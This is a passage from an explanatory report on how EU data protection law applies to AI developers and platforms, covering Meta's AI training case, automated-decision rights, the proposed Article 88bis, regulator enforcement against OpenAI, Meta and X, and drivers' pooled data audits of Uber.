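Meta's AI training plans in Europe tested how much protection this right provides. In April 2025, the company announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and on their interactions with Meta AI. It offered an objection form and promised to honour every form it received. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training on public profile data. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin (case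 15 UKl 2/25).

The judges accepted on a preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. In the balancing step, they gave weight to Meta's plan to use only posts that anyone could already find through a search engine, and to the steps it had taken to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also make their posts private or object. The court reasoned that the prohibition in Article 9 would apply to sensitive data about third parties only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data, an approach it borrowed from case law on search engines.

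That last part is the most open to challenge. If someone mentions a friend's diagnosis in a public post, the friend may not know the post exists, let alone ask for its removal, and cannot make it private. The court also made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings, and its ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an urgent application against Meta by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, for lack of urgency, so that case did not settle the matter either.

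The Cologne judgment also shows how an individual right can help a developer. The court accepted that Meta could use the data of everyone who did not object, partly because they had the option to object. That reasoning is weaker if few people knew they had the option.

Figures on this are scarce. A survey of German Meta users that noyb commissioned in 2025 found that only 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI training. This is evidence of what people prefer, but it does not mean that the other 93% objected. Someone who disliked the plan could have missed the notice, failed to find the form or decided that objecting was not worth the trouble. In the earlier bargaining example, objections from 5% of people would raise the model's error by only about 0.5%, so the developer would have little reason to change its plans.

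### Challenging an automated decision

Suppose Marta applies for a mobile phone contract and a computer turns her down. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or consent exception, Marta can still give her view, contest the result and demand that a human look at her case.

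A company can't always avoid these duties by saying that its software only produced a score and someone else made the decision. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). Marta may therefore have rights against the firm that scored her as well as the one that refused her.

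In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice interpreted the right under Article 15 to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer spent years trying to learn how the company had reached its assessment.

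The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and Marta has 570. The system adds 10 points for every €100 of monthly income and deducts 40 for a missed payment. She would have passed with €300 more income, or without the one missed payment on her record. If she never missed a payment, being told about the deduction lets her challenge the error. A lender that told her only about the income would have given a true explanation but withheld the more useful one. With a complex model there may be dozens of possible explanations,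 so it matters who chooses which ones the applicant receives.

Companies often invoke trade secrets to resist giving explanations. Austrian law generally excluded access where disclosure would endanger a business secret, but the Court ruled that a member state cannot impose such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that the requested information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An independent body can therefore inspect material that the company would otherwise keep to itself. This is much more limited than an audit, because the inspection concerns one person's request and that person may still receive only part of the material.

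Marta's rights also depend on how the company uses AI. If an employee genuinely considers the score along with other evidence, Article 22 may not apply. If a bank builds its system on a general-purpose model, her demand normally goes to the bank as controller. The developer may owe her nothing, even if the model's training caused the problem.

### Article 88bis and the dispute over legitimate interests

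EU lawmakers are considering a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would expressly let organisations rely on legitimate interests, the legal ground developers prefer, to train and operate AI. Organisations would have to document the three-step test and offer an unconditional right to object, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025).

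The member states took time to agree in the Council. Their draft of April 2026 explicitly rejected the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe described the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor as in favour of the article, provided there were safeguards. By 21 May similar language was back in the text, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). Denmark still complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that removing Article 88c left little real simplification for AI.

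The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 and renamed the provision Article 88bis. The article would allow the use of personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen adds that the position requires safeguards and the existing right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if they had got there incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

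| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a ground for AI | Available case by case | Expressly available | Expressly available |
| Balancing against people's rights | Required | Required | Disputed |
| Right to object | Developer can refuse for compelling reasons | Unconditional | Same as today |

The main dispute is over how to balance a company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the Council's text would make AI processing automatically lawful by assuming that the company's interest prevails. The paper says this would cover people who have never used the company's products, and chats or posts from decades ago. It calls the result a "digital expropriation" and says that the added references to the right to object and to organisational safeguards achieve nothing, because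 both already apply.

Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the text as still requiring the developer to weigh people's interests, because Article 88bis refers to the existing ground in Article 6, and that ground includes the balancing step. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis and that people would have a right to object. If this reading is correct, noyb's claim that AI use would be automatically lawful goes too far. But noyb is right that the references to existing rights add little, and an express endorsement from the legislature would probably make courts and regulators more reluctant to find that people's interests outweigh a developer's.

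Supporters of the change want that certainty. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the EDPB accepted legitimate interests as a legal ground in terms that leave regulators the greatest possible discretion and give companies no meaningful assurance. A developer may spend heavily on training and then learn that a regulator disagrees with its assessment. But Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, writes that practitioners could already make a "reasonably robust assumption" that the ground was available, and that the negotiations themselves have increased the uncertainty.

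Others object to the effect on people with little choice about whose software they use. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE) urged governments to reject a leaked draft in September because it would let large technology companies train AI on the data of students and teachers.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany's vote is poor evidence that it opposed Article 88bis. Rudl reports that Germany wanted an impact assessment first, and Cornelißen reports that it thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly. noyb's *KI* (2026) says that Germany had sought to go further and restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies. The Council's position would also make it easier for companies to refuse access requests they consider unfounded or excessive.

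The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In June, a joint draft report by the civil liberties and industry committees largely kept earlier proposals to safeguard individual rights and protections against automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart on the package in October. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can only then start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. For someone in Marta's position, much will depend on whether Parliament insists on the unconditional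 right to object that the Commission first proposed.

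## What can data protection regulators make an AI developer do?

If a developer refuses Marta's access request, she can complain to a data protection regulator free of charge. Every EU member state has at least one. These regulators can demand documents and order changes, which individuals cannot. Developers seldom rely on consent, so the GDPR may constrain them mainly through this public enforcement. The cases so far only partly support this view. Regulators have halted a service or a training plan within weeks, but their formal inquiries take years, and the best-known fine on an AI developer was overturned in court.

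### Powers on paper

Article 58 lets a regulator order a company to provide any information the regulator needs for its work. The regulator can also obtain the personal data the company holds, carry out a data protection audit, and, subject to procedural law, enter the company's premises to examine its equipment. If the regulator finds a breach, it can order the company to change a practice, restrict or ban the use of data, or have data erased. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that a regulator could, where proportionate, make a developer erase an unlawfully used dataset or even the model itself. Such an order could harm a developer far more than a data strike, because the developer might lose a whole training run.

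The regulator can also impose fines. Under Article 83, the maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for less serious breaches, such as failing to report a data breach, is half that.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The DPIA must describe the planned use, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite these measures, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. A DPIA for a training run can therefore show what a developer knew about the risks and when. But the developer writes it, and the GDPR does not require anyone to publish it.

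Regulators check these assessments. In a 2025 case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that the country's social protection department had left required details out of its DPIA for a facial-matching system (DPC, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The DPC also found that the department had no valid legal ground, and gave it nine months to identify one or stop. The department has appealed.

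### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of subscribers, including 440 in Italy. Italy's regulator, the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened a case. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

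Twelve days later the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained models on their data, and give both groups a way to object. It had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. It had to stop using its contract with users as the legal ground for training and rely on either consent or legitimate interests instead. The remaining conditions concerned age checks and a media campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data.

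OpenAI chose legitimate interests. On 28 April it reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI committed to a new form that people across the EU could use to opt out of having their data used for training. In about a month, one national order had changed what people in other countries could do. The Garante could close a market with 1.8 million monthly users, which is a much stronger threat than any one user could make by leaving.

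The Garante also sent OpenAI two written requests for information, and learned far more than the public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong did. OpenAI replied that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and that it had licensed or produced the rest. It said it had filtered out websites that mainly collect personal details, but argued that it could not exclude personal information altogether because the models needed it to learn how language works.

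OpenAI also handed over its DPIA and its assessment of legitimate interests. The first draft of the DPIA dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The legitimate interests assessment had no date, and OpenAI produced it only when asked. The Garante concluded that the company could not prove it had identified a legal ground before it began training. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch, because until then it had offered no service to people in the EU.

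The Garante disclosed much of this when it published its decision in December 2024, but only in summary. It did not publish the assessments themselves, and it removed passages about filtering after training and about OpenAI's defence over the bug. The 99% figure is OpenAI's own. The Garante gathered its evidence by asking questions and did not examine the dataset.

The fine was €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's turnover in 2023. The Garante attributed €9 million to failings over the legal ground, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 to the unreported data breach. The other €5.68 million was for mishandling the media campaign, which OpenAI had begun with a newspaper interview and advertisements that the Garante had not approved. The Garante also ordered a new campaign lasting six months.

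### Why the case collapsed

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled it because the wrong regulator had made it.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads any case that affects people in several member states. Many large technology companies have that office in Ireland, which makes the DPC their lead authority. If a company has no office in the EU, each national regulator can act against it separately. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, though it told the Garante it had already been preparing to do so. The DPC confirmed its role as lead authority on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante sent OpenAI its formal allegations.

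The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. It passed only continuing problems to Ireland, including ChatGPT's false statements about people. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already taken a final decision. The judge reasoned that if competence depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which regulator was competent. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

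This gives companies and regulators a clear rule, but it also lets a developer move a pending case by opening an office. In an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Garante's findings about training. The Garante had already removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

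Other regulators can still handle purely local cases, take over if the lead authority declines a case, and adopt urgent measures for up to three months. The Garante could therefore issue an emergency order against OpenAI, but it would usually have to leave any lasting decision to the DPC.

### Why Irish cases take so long

When the Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads a cross-border case, it investigates, drafts a decision and sends the draft to the other regulators concerned, which can raise reasoned objections. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. The company can comment during the process and go to court afterwards, and the DPC reports that companies did so more often in 2025.

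Data protection regulators can take years to reach a decision, and AI developers may replace a model several times in that period. In 2018 a person used the right of access to ask Meta for information in its databases that users could not get through its automated tools, and Meta refused. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, seven years after the request. In another case, which did not concern AI, the DPC began investigating Google's use of location data in 2020 and fined the company in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026).

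Payment takes longer still, because an Irish court must confirm each fine. The DPC imposed over €530 million in fines in 2025 and collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education authority. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the DPC had levied about €4.5 billion in total, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. A developer that expects years of litigation has less reason to fear a fine than an order that takes effect immediately.

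### Meta, X and the use of informal pressure

The DPC has obtained its clearest results from AI developers without issuing a final decision. In June 2024, Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the DPC raised concerns. The DPC then requested Opinion 28/2024. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, the DPC announced that the company had agreed to clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form and more filtering of personal data. Meta also had to report on how well these safeguards worked. The DPC published a list of the changes, but not the updated risk assessments behind them.

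Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has been more confrontational with X. In 2024 it took X to Ireland's High Court, and X agreed to suspend its use of personal data to train its Grok models, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts for that training. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information.

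The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently created with Grok. It is also examining whether X complied with its duty to carry out impact assessments (GRC Report, *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm*).

In November 2026, X also stopped training, at the DPC's request, on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could reach, but had now committed not to. The DPC did not name the companies.

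These commitments also protect people who never agreed to anything. If Adam connects an AI agent to his email account, the agent can read what Ben wrote to him, and Ben probably does not know the agent exists. A regulator can stop the developer from training on messages from Ben and everyone else who writes to Adam.

Most of the DPC's work on AI attracts less attention. It consists of voluntary supervision, which is separate from formal inquiries and usually ends in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reported in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant'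 increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the outcomes involved transparency. Some companies had resisted openness for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked.

The DPC argues that early engagement is the most effective approach because it can change a product before the product reaches the European market. Data is hard to remove from a trained model, which supports that argument. The DPC also says it is ready to intervene urgently, as it did against X. However, this arrangement lets the regulator see much more than the public can. Outsiders can read the DPC's general findings but not the companies' assessments, so they cannot check whether its recommendations were strict enough or whether a particular company followed them.

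A formal decision would normally set out more of the evidence, but by early December 2026 the DPC appeared not to have announced a final decision in either Grok inquiry, or in the one it opened in September 2024 into a Google AI model. Italy's Garante (2026) issued a warning about deepfakes made with tools such as Grok and ChatGPT, but addressed it to the tools' users. No EU regulator seems to have settled, in a decision that still stands, whether a developer lawfully trained a general-purpose model.

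### Limits of the remit and of the staff

Data protection regulators can investigate AI only where it involves personal data. They can ask whether a training set contains medical records or why a chatbot invents facts about someone. They could not use the GDPR to demand tests of whether a model helps people make weapons or escapes its operators' control. Such tests are closer to the work of the EU's AI Office. If a model is anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test, much of its later use may also fall outside the regulators' remit.

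Data protection regulators can, however, consider some harms beyond the misuse of personal data. A data protection impact assessment must cover risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, which can include discrimination. Italy's regulator, the Garante, demanded age checks from OpenAI partly because ChatGPT might give children unsuitable answers.

Staffing is a tighter constraint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 employees at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million, which it also uses to regulate Irish schools, hospitals and sports clubs. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and it attributes some of the increase, and some of the cases' added complexity, to complainants who used AI. Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies and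 other data controllers. Few of its employees are likely to be able to examine a large model's weights, and AI companies compete to hire people who can. The DPC says that it sets priorities by risk so that its resources benefit the largest number of people.

A regulator with few technical staff has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, which can be wrong. During an inquiry into data transfers, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store Europeans' data on servers in China. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that it had stored some there, which the DPC had not discovered itself. The DPC opened a new inquiry and that November used its power to enter premises to inspect TikTok's offices. Published accounts of the ChatGPT case and the first Grok inquiry mention no comparable inspection. The Garante sent OpenAI written questions and later held a hearing with the company, and the DPC sent X several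 rounds of questions about Grok. Organised complainants can direct a small staff towards a problem, as Uber drivers did before the Dutch regulator fined the company.

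## What do people gain by pooling their individual rights?

An Uber driver who asks for a copy of their data can learn what each trip paid, but not whether other drivers earn more for similar trips or whether Uber now keeps a larger share of fares across the city. Answering those questions requires many drivers' records. The GDPR gives nobody a general right to see the records of a whole workforce, but each driver can obtain their own and give them to someone who combines them with other drivers' records. Drivers in Britain, which kept the right of access after leaving the EU, have pooled their data this way, and drivers in France have pooled their complaints.

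### How drivers audited Uber

When Uber launched in Britain, the fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 the company began introducing "dynamic pricing" in London. An algorithm now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

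In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' pay before and after the change. The researchers, at the University of Oxford, worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain and understand their data. Each driver signed an affidavit allowing the organisation to make a subject access request on their behalf and receive the reply. The audit used 258 replies that arrived between October 2023 and December 2024 and covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

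A reply usually contained 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of Uber's systems. No single table listed the fare, Uber's share and the driver's pay for each trip. The payment records did not include a trip number, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their timestamps. They worked out what the columns meant using Uber's own guide, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers.

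The files were sensitive, since some recorded nearly a decade of a person's working life. The researchers wrote a cleaning tool that ran on one laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office, which only a senior member of staff could use. Before the combined data went to Oxford, another program removed names, email addresses and other sensitive details, and replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code. Worker Info Exchange or the driver could trace the code back to a person, but the researchers could not.

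Drivers also influenced what the audit measured. At a workshop, 15 drivers saw a chart of hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a job. Drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line".

### What changed under dynamic pricing

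Pay fell on both measures. The figures below are averages adjusted for inflation, before drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs.

| Hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The two results differ because of waiting time. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Uber does not pay for that time, so adding drivers costs it little.

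Uber had said publicly that its share of fares remained stable. The audit found that the mean share was still 25%, but the median had risen to 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and made a loss on others, where it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Binns and colleagues also found that, although Uber's average share per trip was stable, it began taking a larger share of higher fares. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it instead keeps 15% of the lower fare and 35% of the higher one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £15.50. Before its other costs, Uber kept an average of £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on a trip after dynamic pricing was introduced, 38% more than the £8.47 it kept from January 2020 to February 2022. A driver might have noticed the pattern in their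 own file, but could not have shown that it applied to drivers generally.

Uber and the researchers disagree partly because they define the company's share differently. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers weekly averages that deduct passenger discounts and third-party fees from its share. The researchers left out the discounts because Uber chooses to offer them, and the fees because they reimburse costs such as London's congestion charge. The researchers also could not link either to particular trips.

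Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about the trip, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored far below zero on trips in 2023. The disruption may have been temporary, because a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on trips in 2024. Drivers could perhaps relearn which jobs pay well, as long as Uber does not change its pricing again.

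### How far can the sample be trusted?

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, so the audit covered roughly one in 400. The sample's size is a smaller problem than how it was selected. The drivers had volunteered for a scheme run by a campaigning organisation, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to volunteer. They were also slightly younger than the drivers in a 2019 study based on Uber's own records, with 58% under 40 compared with 52%. Even if the ages had matched perfectly, the volunteers could still have been unusually badly paid.

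Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year on either side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. If gains and losses were evenly split across the workforce, drivers whose hourly pay fell would have to have been more than four times as likely to end up in this group as drivers whose pay rose. That is possible, but it would be a very strong bias. The sample could also be biased in the other direction, since drivers who left Uber because the pay had become too low would not have records for the whole period. It seems fairly safe to conclude that many drivers lost income, but much less safe to put the share at about 80%.

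The audit also could not isolate the cause. Traffic, passenger demand and the number of drivers may all have changed at the same time, and drivers blamed a recruitment drive for some of the extra waiting. The finding about Uber's share is more secure, because dynamic pricing is what allowed that share to vary from trip to trip.

The researchers could also see only what Uber had put in the files. The passenger fare column stopped showing the actual fare in February 2022 and wasn't usable again until dynamic pricing began, so the audit has no figures for Uber's share in the year immediately before the change. The files also record what drivers were paid, but not the rules the algorithm followed. Some drivers suspected that the system sends fewer jobs to people who have just turned one down. An investigator would probably need Uber's code, internal documents or experiments to confirm this.

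Other groups may struggle to repeat the exercise. Getting replies often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and Binns and colleagues doubt that researchers could manage it without a specialist organisation. They want laws that require platforms to publish such information directly. FairFare, a similar American project that collected drivers' records without relying on the GDPR, influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it. The EU's Platform Work Directive will also require more openness about algorithms, but only three member states had adopted the necessary laws by the eve of the December deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

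Worker Info Exchange uses the audit as evidence in its campaigns, but the audit did not oblige Uber to change how it pays drivers. Drivers need a court, a regulator or a new law to force that change.

### What the Amsterdam court ordered

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They wanted their personal data and an explanation of how Uber's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Other drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and to give meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

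That order covered more than the files in the Oxford audit because it included the logic of certain decisions as well as their results, but it applied to only a handful of people. Mass requests and a lawsuit therefore complement each other, because the requests can show that a pattern is widespread and the lawsuit can force the company to explain part of the cause.

In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of the decisions. Nobody had heard those drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software. A company therefore can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions merely by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

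### The €825 million fine

In France, 171 drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, under the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest ever under the GDPR.

According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could be permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed, and the regulator found that the company had not told them enough about how it made these decisions.

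Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It argues that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

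The appeal may reduce or overturn Uber's fine, but probably not for the reason Italy's case against OpenAI failed. The Rome court held that the wrong regulator had acted, whereas the Dutch regulator is Uber's lead authority.

The same French complaints also led to a €290 million fine in August 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States, and Uber is appealing that fine too. Complaints from 171 people, represented by an organisation, have therefore led to more than €1.1 billion in contested fines. They needed no bargaining power because a public body could investigate and punish Uber on the basis of their complaints. However, the process was slow, and a fine does not compensate the drivers who lost work. It is also unclear how much the investigation contributed to Uber's change of practice, compared with the Amsterdam rulings or public criticism.

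### Who may act for a group?

Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can mandate a non-profit body to act for them if it has public-interest aims and works on data protection. The body can complain to a regulator, sue the company, and challenge the regulator's decision or inaction in court. It can claim compensation for them only where national law allows. Article 80 does not mention access requests, so an organisation that makes them for others, as Worker Info Exchange does, relies on a person's ordinary authority to appoint a representative.

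Mandates work for people who know they have a problem, but are less useful to job applicants who don't know that a hiring model has marked them down. Article 80(2) could help these applicants in member states that have chosen to let organisations act without a mandate, although such organisations cannot claim compensation. In a case brought by a German consumer association against Meta, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that such an organisation need not first identify a particular victim (C-319/20).

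The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, goes further for consumers. Every member state must allow approved bodies, such as consumer associations, to bring actions over breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. These bodies can seek an order to stop a practice without getting each consumer's authorization or proving that anyone lost money. They can also seek compensation or refunds for a group. Each member state decides whether its own residents must opt in to such a claim or are included unless they opt out.

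| Route | Does each person have to agree? | What the organisation can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Article 80(1) | Yes | Action by a regulator, court orders and, where national law allows, compensation |
| Article 80(2), where a member state has adopted it | No | Action by a regulator and court orders |
| Representative Actions Directive | Not for an order to stop; national rules vary for compensation | An order to stop the practice, compensation or refunds |

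The directive's rule on evidence could also matter for oversight. If the organisation has produced the evidence reasonably available to it and shows that the company holds more, a court must be able to order the company to disclose the rest. Confidentiality and proportionality limit such orders, so a company's bias tests could stay secret, as Workday's did.

Uber drivers could not use the directive to dispute their pay, because it protects people only when they act outside their trade or profession. It therefore covers someone who chats with an AI model at home, as a consumer, but probably not a freelance illustrator whose professional portfolio ended up in a training set.

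That leaves workers with Article 80. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a study by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes widespread underenforcement of data rights at work and recommends requiring every member state to let organisations act without a mandate. This would help workers who fear retaliation if they sign a complaint. It would also let an organisation pursue a case that some workers do not want, so the choice of organisation would matter more.

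### Should it matter why someone asks?

Under the current GDPR, a company may refuse a request or charge for it if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It may not refuse just because the person wants the data for a purpose unrelated to data protection. In October 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their dental records even though they wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist (C-307/22).

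The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let a company refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", according to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*. The company would still bear the burden of proof. But under an accompanying recital, it would only need to establish the abuse to a "reasonable level", and people would be expected to specify which information they want.

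Both changes would make it harder to repeat the Oxford audit inside the EU. The British drivers' affidavits authorised requests for the purposes of worker advocacy and research, so a company could cite a similar document as proof that the requests had another purpose. Drivers would also find it hard to specify which of 40 or more files they wanted before they knew the files existed.

The German employers' confederation BDA (2026) argues that the Commission is right to let companies refuse such requests, but that the regulation itself must define when a request is excessive. Employers reasonably worry that a former employee might demand a search through years of emails mainly to obtain a larger settlement, leaving the company to bear the cost of a search that has little to do with privacy.

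Critics reply that motives are a poor test. A 2025 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, argues that a company cannot know a person's true intention and that people could simply say their purpose was data protection. The result would be more litigation over the same requests. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung study points out that workers in some countries bear the burden of proof but have no formal procedure for obtaining an employer's evidence before trial. A worker in a dispute over unpaid hours might then have no way to get their shift records except through such a request.

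The EU's data protection authorities take a position between the two. They agree that the law should clarify what counts as abuse, but SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that they do not think a request should count as abuse just because it has a purpose beyond data protection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they would look for an abusive intention instead. This would probably protect a pooled audit while still letting a company refuse someone who made requests only to harass it.

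### Testing the proposal on past cases

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, examined how four workplace cases might have gone under the Commission's proposal. The cases, which included some against Uber and Ola, had all ended in enforcement by a regulator or a successful legal claim. Turki summarises their results.

In the Amsterdam access case, Uber could have argued that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers might then have had to narrow their requests, contest a refusal or hire a lawyer to get data that Uber already held.

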